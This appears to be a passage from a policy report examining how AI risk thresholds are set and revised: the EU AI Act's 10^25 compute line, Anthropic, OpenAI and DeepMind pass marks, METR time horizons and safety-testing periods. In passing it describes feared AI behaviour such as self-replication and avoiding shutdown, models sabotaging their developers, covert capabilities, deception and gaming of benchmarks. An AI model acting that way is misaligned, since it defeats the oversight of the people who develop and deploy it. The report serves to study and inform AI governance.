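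When the company notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model is an exception. It has to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast test results showing that the model is well behind the leading models. It can't argue that its safeguards remove the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage a systemic risk that still exists. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument and end if the Commission accepts it, but the company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

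The Commission can also designate an individual model below the line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers things like the model's training data, its autonomy and how many businesses use it. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

Developers in the upper tier must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

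Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the 10^25 threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission change non-essential parts of a law under authority given by the legislators. The Commission prepares one in consultation with national authorities and experts (Carey, 2025, *Regulating Uncertainty*). The Parliament and the Council then have three months, which they can extend to six, in which either can block it.

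The wording makes revision a duty as well as a power, and the European Commission accepts in its *General FAQ* that it "must adjust this threshold when necessary". But the Commission decides when a change is necessary, and the article sets no date for considering one. The Commission can also amend the Act's list of high-risk uses, but it has to review that list every year, according to the AI Act Service Desk. Critics could point to a missed annual review, but would find it much harder to show that the Commission had broken a duty to act "when necessary".

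### A second number, revised in three months

The Act didn't specify how much compute makes a model general-purpose. Its explanatory text mentions models with at least a billion parameters, trained on "a large amount of data", but gives no figure for the amount of data.

In April 2025, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that handles these rules, proposed a threshold of 10^22 operations in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025). It reasoned that models with a billion parameters typically took about that much compute to train. The final guidelines, published on 18 July, raised the threshold to 10^23 for almost the same reason, saying this was the typical compute for a model of that size trained on "a large amount of data". By the rule of thumb, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^22 operations after about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^23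 after about 17 trillion, so the amount of training data implied by the threshold grew tenfold in three months.

A footnote in the guidelines explains the change. The AI Office's list of example models had included several trained with less than 10^23 operations, but universities and non-profit groups had built those purely for research. The Commission decided they were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. It changed its mind about which developers to regulate and chose the example models accordingly, without learning anything new about what a model can do at 10^22 operations.

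The figure also became less binding. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two versions, notes that the draft presumed any text or image model above the figure to be general-purpose, while the final guidelines treat the figure as an "indicative criterion". The rules don't cover a model that can only transcribe speech, even if it took 10^24 operations to train, but they can cover an unusually versatile model that took less than 10^23.

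The guidelines contain other numbers that depend on 10^25, but these shouldn't make it harder to change, as numbers built on a threshold sometimes can. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies somebody else's model may become responsible for the result if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the company can't find out how much compute the original took, and the model is in the upper tier, it uses a third of 10^25 instead, or about 3 × 10^24. Because this fallback is a fraction of the main threshold, it would change automatically if the Commission changed 10^25.

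### How many models are above 10^25?

Epoch AI's data showed four models above 10^25 operations at the end of 2023, 24 at the end of 2024 and about 30 in April 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) used Epoch AI's data to forecast how many there would be by the end of 2028.

Their method starts with the total computing for AI and works down to individual models. They assumed that the total grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of the 6.3-fold growth in Epoch AI's records and the 3.4-fold growth in a more detailed forecast, which they gave three times as much weight. They allotted 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

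They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, assuming the 2017–2023 pattern would continue. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of the training compute. A program filled each size class with randomly chosen models until the compute ran out. It did this 1,000 times with different assumptions about the growth rate and the largest model's share of the total.

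| By the end of | Models above 10^25, median (90% interval) | Models above 10^26, median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The forecast has had only weak tests so far. Kumar and Manning's method reproduces the counts for 2020–2023, but they fitted it to those same years. It gives 23 models for the end of 2024, close to the actual 24, although they used the size of that year's largest model as an input.

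The Act could put more or fewer models in the upper tier than these counts do. Some models are available only in China, and the database leaves out less notable ones. Many of the figures are also outsiders' estimates, which were generally too high in Anthropic's case.

Even so, the number of models above the line is very likely to keep growing, because it is a running total and training runs are getting bigger. Kumar and Manning also counted the models within a factor of ten of the largest one at the time. The median for that count is only 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no clear trend. So the number above the line is growing mostly because the line is fixed, and much less because more companies are close to the frontier.

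### Requests for a different number

Carey expected the Commission to use its power often because training compute was growing so fast. The first public sign that it might do so came in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it said had cost far less to train than rival models. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reported that the Commission was discussing an update. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, said many models were probably above the threshold already, but DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute".

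By July the Commission had a plan to update the threshold and was going to brief national governments at a meeting on 18 September, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. France and Germany wanted a higher line to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, also supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption. (The Act already lets companies argue that their model is an exception, so the experts may have wanted an easier or clearer procedure.)

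Seven months after the planned briefing, the Commission still hadn't committed to an update. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) called the threshold outdated and expected tens of models to pass it in the coming months.

The EU then amended the AI Act without changing this number. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Parliament and the Council adopted in May 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems and changed several other parts of the law. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* shows the text as of 27 July 2026 and labels the passages that the Omnibus changed. The 10^25 figure and the Commission's duty to amend it are both still there, without labels. Enforcement began on 2 August, and the Commission seems not to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold by early December.

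The EU changed other parts of the Act through the Omnibus, a full legislative amendment, while the Commission did not use its power to change the threshold by delegated act, which takes much less work. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that the Commission preferred not to tie the threshold to its wider simplification of digital rules. It may have wanted to keep the number out of the bargaining between the Parliament and the Council, but it didn't change the number separately either.

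### Why the number stayed

Bertuzzi sees a tension between keeping the rules up to date and keeping them predictable. A company that plans its training runs a year ahead needs to know which duties will apply. But the need for predictability is mainly a reason not to lower the threshold. Raising it would free some companies from duties without adding any for others, and the Commission could give plenty of notice. The Commission was also willing to change another threshold, from 10^22 to 10^23, about two weeks before the rules for general-purpose models began to apply.

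That revision is a useful comparison because the same institution was considering both numbers in the same year and unit. The lower figure was only in draft guidelines, so no other institution could block the change. The change also relieved small developers without exempting any leading model from the rules. Changing 10^25 would be more contentious because there are good reasons both to raise it and to lower it.

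In Recital 111, the legislators named better algorithms and more efficient hardware as developments that might call for adjusting the threshold. Heim and Koessler pointed out that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models has to rise as they get bigger, while one meant to identify every model that could do serious harm has to fall as algorithms improve. The European Commission has more or less answered this in its guidelines, where it expects the bar for high-impact capabilities to change over time and rejects a fixed level. That reading favours a higher threshold, which makes it more surprising that the Commission hasn't proposed one.

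But a higher threshold might have worked badly. If the Commission had announced an increase to 10^26 at the September 2025 meeting, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 would have escaped the presumption, including some that advanced the frontier, assuming the figures from Anthropic's co-founder are right. The Commission could still have designated them one by one, but only after noticing each model and making a case against it. With the threshold at 10^25, the developer has to notify the Commission and argue for any exception. Anthropic now recommends 10^25 for large developers in American law, so at least one frontier company seems to consider it reasonable.

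This is probably the best argument for keeping the threshold. A threshold that is too low can still work if companies can quickly get harmless models exempted. How well that works depends on how fast the Commission can decide their cases. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff. At Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2026, that is about two models per person. This seems manageable if most of the models are old or similar, but less so if many developers contest their status.

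The lack of a better measure only partly explains why the EU has kept 10^25. In its draft, the AI Office called benchmarks "too immature" to decide whether a model is general-purpose, and described compute as an imperfect proxy but the best metric for legal certainty. That is a reason to keep measuring compute, but not to keep the threshold at 10^25. Still, the lack of a better measure makes raising the threshold riskier, because the Commission has no other automatic way to catch a capable model trained with little compute.

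Workload probably mattered too, since a busy office is likely to postpone a decision that has no deadline. In the same period the Commission was preparing guidelines, a code of practice and its first enforcement of the rules. The European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines for standards on high-risk systems, and that by October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested standards for general-purpose models.

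Companies may also have had little reason to press hard for a higher threshold. The Commission couldn't fine them under these rules until August 2026, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An AI developer would have benefited much less from a higher European threshold in 2025 than computer makers in the 1990s, who stood to gain sales as soon as the president raised the export limit.

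The Commission has most likely kept 10^25 because it faced reasons on both sides and had no deadline for choosing. Carey argues that the threshold was arbitrary from the start and merely deferred the real decision about risk. If so, a delegated act would require the Commission to make that decision, and somebody would have a good objection to any choice it made. Leaving the number alone attracts less criticism, even from people who think it is wrong.

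By the four-part test, it is too early to say the threshold has hardened. Other values were equally defensible in 2023, and the number has stayed. Its original purpose has partly lapsed, since 10^25 operations no longer distinguishes the leading models, though it still covers many of them. But there is little sign that it has become harder to change. The procedure is the same as in 2024, and the related figures in the guidelines would adjust automatically. Nobody is known to have proposed a specific new value and failed to get it adopted.

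The European case also makes California's decision to drop the Attorney General's power to revise the threshold look less important. If the Attorney General had kept that power, companies and safety advocates would probably have pushed for opposite changes there too, and 10^26 might well have stayed. The power would still have made a change easier for an official who wanted one, but the law would also have needed something to force a decision, such as a deadline for publishing either a new number or the reasons for keeping the old one.

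The pressure on the Commission should increase now that it can impose fines. If it raises the threshold in 2027 after companies complain, that would suggest it had kept 10^25 mainly because too little was at stake.

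## How are pass marks in dangerous-capability tests chosen, and do they last?

AI companies can change their own thresholds much more easily than California or the EU can change theirs. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the safety policy, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic revised the policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. If old numbers stay in place mainly because the procedures for changing them are demanding, the numbers in company policies should rarely become fixed.

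Many of these numbers are pass marks, the test scores that companies use to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold. In these tests, a pass is bad news because it means the model can do something dangerous.

### From a feared harm to a test score

One of the harms that Anthropic (2023) considered in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy was a model that copies itself to new computers, gets hold of money and avoids being shut down. The company got from this fear to a decision in five steps:

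1. It limited the policy to catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
2. It set a capability threshold at early signs that a model could replicate itself in a laboratory, with nobody trying to stop it.
3. It listed five test tasks, meant to take a human expert roughly 2 to 8 hours each. In one, the model had to write a program that spreads to poorly protected computers. In another, it had to add a feature to a well-known web framework.
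4. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, and set the pass mark at half of the tasks.
5. It promised to pause training if a model reached the mark before stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, were ready.

Every step required judgement. It isn't obvious, for example, that how well a model adds a feature to a web framework is a good guide to whether it could survive on the open internet. Anthropic admitted that experts disagreed about which threats were realistic, which abilities mattered and how to test for them.

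The company gave reasons for both figures in the pass mark. It counted a task as passed at one success in ten because a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily, and it chose 50% so that a model would reach the pass mark before it was really dangerous. These reasons support a low bar, but not 50% in particular. With only five tasks, any figure from 45% to 60% would require passing three.

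Chance also played a large part. If the tries are independent, a model that succeeds on 10% of its tries at every task has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of passing any one task and about a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five. A model exactly at Anthropic's one-in-ten level would therefore have failed to set off the alarm almost a quarter of the time. At a 5% success rate, the chance of setting off the alarm falls to 32%.

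The result also depends on how hard the testers try. Anthropic allowed about $1,000 of computing per attempt, which it estimated was roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's work, but a determined criminal might spend more.

*Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), objects that a pass mark of half the tasks is hard to relate to any level of risk to society. It prefers a limit such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe. This is a risk threshold, and nobody can yet reliably estimate the chances that such thresholds depend on.

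### What Anthropic did with its first numbers

The autonomy pass mark lasted thirteen months. Anthropic had described the five tasks as placeholders, and it later acknowledged replacing them in its own testing before updating the policy, which arguably broke the rules. In October 2024 the company turned the mark into a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing and faster preparation but no longer automatically bring in stronger safeguards. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and it no longer thought that these abilities, at the level it first considered, called for ASL-3.

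The 2023 policy also required Anthropic to retest after every fourfold rise in "effective compute" and every three months. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computing a model would have needed without any improvement in training methods. If a developer doubles its computing and better methods make each operation twice as useful, effective compute rises fourfold.

Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that the tests would trigger well before the danger level. If a model just misses the pass mark, the next test comes after another fourfold rise, when the model is still a factor of 1.5 below the danger level (6 ÷ 4). The buffer therefore has to be larger than the interval between tests. But an interval of two with a buffer of three would leave the same margin, as would eight and twelve. OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose different intervals. In its first framework, published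 in December 2023, OpenAI called for retesting after a twofold rise, while Google DeepMind, in its first framework of May 2024, aimed to retest after every sixfold rise.

In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, since nobody could predict capabilities well enough to say how large a buffer was. Anthropic said the tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish the buffer.

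| | September 2023 | October 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Half of five placeholder tasks | A checkpoint that prompts more testing | No fixed score |
| Timetable | Every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months | Every fourfold rise or six months of later improvements | A public risk report every three to six months |
| Safety buffer | Sixfold | Informal estimates | No fixed figure |

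According to Anthropic, the July 2026 version, 3.4, was still in force in early December. It requires the company to publish an analysis, in addition to its regular risk reports, when it releases a significantly more capable model. The company must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

The 2024 revision also shifted the burden of proof. Under the 2023 rule, a model stayed under the ordinary safeguards unless it reached the pass mark, so a badly run test made the model look safe. After 2024, Anthropic had to make a case that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, in the wording of version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. A weak test is then a reason for more safeguards, at least if the company is honest about how weak it is. The new standard was stricter in principle, but also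 vaguer.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 2023 framework graded models from low to critical risk in several categories, and the company promised not to release anything above medium. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) replaced it and tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible to qualify.

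Persuasion, which had been a category in 2023, didn't fit those criteria, so OpenAI dropped it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found the company's argument unconvincing and reported a recommendation from o3, an OpenAI model, to bring persuasion back at least as a subject of research. After the change, models no longer had to pass a persuasion test, so the old pass mark no longer applied.

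The remaining thresholds did have consequences. In June 2025, as its models approached the "High" threshold for biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and more security. In August 2026 it determined that its upcoming model Astra may have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was then rewriting the framework. This second major revision began within a year and a half of the first, when a model was at or near the top of the scale.

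Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar design. Its thresholds are called critical capability levels, and the first version relied on "early warning" tests meant to trigger before a model reached one. Anthropic describes both rivals' frameworks as effects of its own policy. So the idea of linking safeguards to dangerous abilities spread from company to company, but each company chose its own numbers. A developer gains little from matching a competitor's pass mark, because each tests its own models with its own methods.

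### Why METR uses 50%

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, grew out of the group that advised Anthropic on its 2023 autonomy tasks. In 2025 it proposed measuring a model by its "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 50% of the time. That 50% figure did spread widely in AI testing.

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. The curve is logistic, an S-shape that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

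p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and k sets how steeply p falls as t increases.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours, and its 80% horizon is one fifth of that, or 2 hours. For p to be 0.8, (t / h)^k has to equal 1/4, so (1/5)^k = 1/4 and k is about 0.86. The other points on the curve follow:

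| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 10% | 128 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 90% | 47 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes |

This model can do 10-hour tasks or only 3-minute tasks, depending on how reliable it has to be. The right level of reliability depends on the danger. Someone using AI to break into computers can easily try again, so even 10% may be enough. A company that lets a model run its systems unchecked needs far better than 99%.

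According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, the tasks would have to be very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Under the formula for the horizon, an error of one percentage point in the measured success rate also shifts the estimate about 25 times as much at 99% as at 50%, on a logarithmic scale. METR expects the trend at higher success rates to look much the same, since the trends at 50% and 80% have been very similar.

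The 3 minutes in the table is a shaky extrapolation, though. METR (2026) notes that the curve has only two adjustable parameters, so the 80% horizon isn't a fully independent estimate. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the whole curve can flatten, which can lower the model's 80% horizon even if it does just as well on short tasks as before.

METR had good reasons to prefer 50% to 99%, but they concern measurement and don't show that danger begins when a model succeeds half the time. The measure became popular anyway. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by foxphilip, describes the chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, and forecasters use it to project future abilities.

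A rough estimate from METR's curve suggests that Anthropic's decision to drop its first pass mark in 2024 made a practical difference. In early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. If its curve were as steep as the one in the example, it would succeed on about one try in ten at tasks of nearly 11 hours, longer than any Anthropic had in mind in 2023. If Anthropic's tasks resembled METR's, the model could well have met the old mark some months before Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

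### When models outgrew the tests

By early 2026 the time horizon had become hard to measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a company had set a pass mark at 20 hours, nobody could have said whether the model was above it.

The tests had few difficult tasks left. METR (2026) noted in a progress report that most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less. *How to game the METR plot* adds that at one point only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for new models, so solving two more would raise the success rate on them by 14 percentage points. Many of the 14 were cybersecurity and machine-learning problems, which AI companies were training their models on anyway.

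METR responded by adding tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers tasks that would take people much longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish work that takes a person about a week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

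Longer tasks fix the problem only for a while. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a model with a one-week horizon would reach ten weeks in about a year. Timing experts on tasks that take weeks is also expensive, so METR has to rely more on estimates of how long people would take.

Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are out before they finish.

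Anthropic dealt with this "zone of ambiguity" by adding safeguards without settling whether a model had crossed the threshold. That seems sensible, because unnecessary safeguards do much less harm than a missed bioweapon would. But the company found that its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

Anthropic had similar trouble with automated AI research. When it released Claude Opus 4.6, also in February, it judged that the model didn't cross the relevant threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective than it would like. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, so this safeguard no longer depended on the disputed judgement.

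By August, the company's evidence was more like an argument than a test result. The section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misaligned models (models with harmful goals of their own) makes its case with eight claims, including that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". It also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Such an argument can draw on much more evidence than a score can, but it is much harder for outsiders to check and gives a company more room to reach the answer it wants.

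### A threshold at double speed

Anthropic still has one important numerical threshold, which since February 2026 has been whether AI is doubling the pace of AI progress. For the threshold to be met under version 3.4, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest pace it has sustained without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. Automated research must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

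In Anthropic's example, computing and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute rises ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold rise (9 × 9). This is a much bigger change than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice as much research doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress.

The factor of two has stayed the same, but Anthropic has kept adjusting what it applies to. In April 2026 the company clarified that the factor refers to the pace of progress in capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

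The August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, recounts that METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

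Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean anything. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so the evidence was hard to debate in public. Cotra, who hadn't worked on the assessment or seen the redacted parts, read the public version and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had crossed the threshold.

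On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document that describes a model's abilities and risks) that this model didn't meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the threshold concerns a trend across models. Using a forecast also avoids waiting for test scores, which can show that research has sped up only after it has happened.

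*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security could keep up. Version 3.4 lists other plans, including comprehensive records of AI development inside the company and ambitious security research. It doesn't automatically require a pause at this threshold, so the pause was a new decision by Anthropic's leaders.

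### Do companies move their own bars?

Critics suspect that companies relax their thresholds when a model gets close to them or a competitor gets ahead. The clearest evidence is in the rules about competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, under its new framework, might release even a model with "critical risk" if another company had already released a similar one. OpenAI had earlier promised to release nothing above medium risk.

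Anthropic moved in the same direction more slowly. In 2023 it wrote that another company's dangerous model would not justify releasing a dangerous one of its own, and it promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it couldn't commit to following on its own. It now promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead. If the industry-wide risk is high, Anthropic can argue that its own models add little to that risk, but its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the risk report.

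The timing of some smaller changes also looks convenient. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to no longer cover theft of a model by sophisticated insiders. In July 2026 it tightened the definition of doubled progress, a week before the date for which METR later got a figure of 1.97. Anthropic had an argument for each change. It argued, for example, that few employees could steal a model, and that the biological threat it worried about was more likely to come from many users getting past a model's filters. These arguments may be good, but they don't rule out that Anthropic made the changes partly because it needed them.

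The companies' best defence is that the early numbers were poor measures. This is convincing for the autonomy tasks, which Anthropic had called placeholders from the start, and for the sixfold buffer, because a buffer that nobody can measure doesn't protect anyone. Keeping either number for the sake of consistency would have made testing worse.

It is less convincing for the 2026 rewrite, because Anthropic gave competition as a reason. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. That may be true, but it has nothing to do with whether the pass marks were accurate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, says it is better for the company to be honest about constraints than to retain promises it won't keep. The paper also raises the concern that other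 companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

Both sides therefore seem to be right about different changes. Companies replaced most of the test scores because the tests were bad, and they weakened some of the promises attached to the scores because they were afraid of falling behind. Weakening the promises matters more for safety, because even a precise threshold does little good if the company can go ahead anyway. A company that has firmly promised to stop may still do so even if its threshold is vague.

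Anthropic has also made changes that critics of loosening should welcome. It added a threshold for automated research in 2024, and in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. It also declared its most demanding threshold met when it could have waited for more data.

### What outlasted the scores

By the four-part test, these pass marks were arbitrary but didn't last. Other values were equally defensible, the original reasons often stopped applying, and the companies changed the numbers within a year or two. Nobody outside the companies had adapted to the numbers. No customer or rival had to do anything when Anthropic stopped using five placeholder tasks, whereas typists had to retrain to leave QWERTY.

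The evidence is mixed on whether the categories of danger last longer than the scores, although whole teams and testing programmes grow up around the categories. Biological weapons have been in every version of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. But OpenAI dropped persuasion, and Anthropic, which listed cyberattacks among the main dangers in 2023, has no separate threshold for them in version 3.4 of its policy. Anthropic also changed self-replication from a trigger to a checkpoint, and its current policy focuses more on models that might sabotage the company using them. Biology probably lasted because people still consider it one of the worst dangers, which is a good reason to keep it.

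METR's 50% level is more likely to become hard to change. METR has replaced or extended its tasks twice since 2025, yet people still quote the 50% horizon. Each new result is more useful because readers can compare it with earlier ones, which gives METR a reason to keep the level even where another would suit a particular danger better. Changing it is still easy, because METR can calculate an 80% horizon from the same data and already publishes one. It would become harder if companies or governments began to write time horizons into their rules. For example, a law that applied to models with a 50% horizon above 100 hours would turn a choice METR made for statistical convenience into a judgement about how reliable a dangerous model has to be.

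## Who decided how long safety testing should last?

Testers who have two months with a model will usually find more problems than testers who have two days, so a company can make a model look safer just by stopping early. The testing periods that companies and governments have used or proposed differ widely, partly because they serve different purposes.

| Period | What it covers | Who chose it |
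|---|---|---|
| About six months | Work on GPT-4 before its release in 2023 | OpenAI |
| Days | Some testers' time with o3 in 2025 | OpenAI |
| Up to 30 days | US government access before a model goes to other partners | The White House, 2026 |
| 14 days | Wait before a new model helps with AI research | Anthropic, for itself |
| 60–90 days | The same wait, as a proposed law | Dario Amodei |
| 15 days | Reporting a critical safety incident | California |
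| 72 hours | Reporting a safety incident | New York |

### From six months to a few days

OpenAI reported in its document on GPT-4's risks that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the launch, partly because it was concerned that racing between companies would lower safety standards. Nobody seems to have set six months as a standard in advance. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, and it has also described the safety work as lasting eight months. Fortune (2023) described the six months as fine-tuning for both safety and ease of use, so only part of the time was spent looking for dangers.

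Two years later, some testers of OpenAI's o3 model had only days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarizes a Financial Times report in which people involved complained that tests were less thorough and had too few resources. They thought OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its process faster, which is plausible. Comparing these few days with the six months for GPT-4 may also exaggerate the change, because the six months covered all of OpenAI's safety work on that model, not just the time particular testers had.

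According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside tests until recently often took place on the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. METR noted that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time", but extra days just before release might not have helped much. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

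Companies have started to give evaluators earlier access to their models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, noted that OpenAI set no terms of access when it announced the plan in September. In November it signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. If continuous assessment becomes normal, the number of days allowed for testing before a release will matter less.

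### How 90 days became 30

In May 2026 the Trump administration was preparing an order on government access to advanced models before their launch. According to sources cited by the Colorado television station KRDO, one version allowed up to 90 days, while some AI companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days. Trump then called off the signing, which *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) attributes to a few last-minute calls. The order he signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days. The lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), lists this as one of two notable changes.

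Nobody seems to have published a technical case for 14, 30 or 90 days. The final figure of 30 looks like a compromise, though much closer to the companies' 14. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also gives agencies 30 days for five unrelated tasks, such as setting up a clearinghouse for software flaws, so the number may have come easily to its drafters.

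Taking part is voluntary, and the testing period can be shorter than 30 days. The period ends when the developer releases the model to other "trusted partners", so the public may have to wait longer. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, thinks there is a lot to resolve in 30 days. Government testers and the developer may disagree about how serious a flaw is or how to fix it, and even an agreed fix takes time to roll out.

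An early case didn't fit the timetable well. According to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, the administration asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with customers approved one at a time. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* uses this case to ask how long a review can last and what happens when time runs out. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration still hadn't published its framework by mid-October. Outsiders therefore couldn't look up the answers.

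### A wait before the next model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a waiting period for another purpose, to limit how fast AI can improve itself. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

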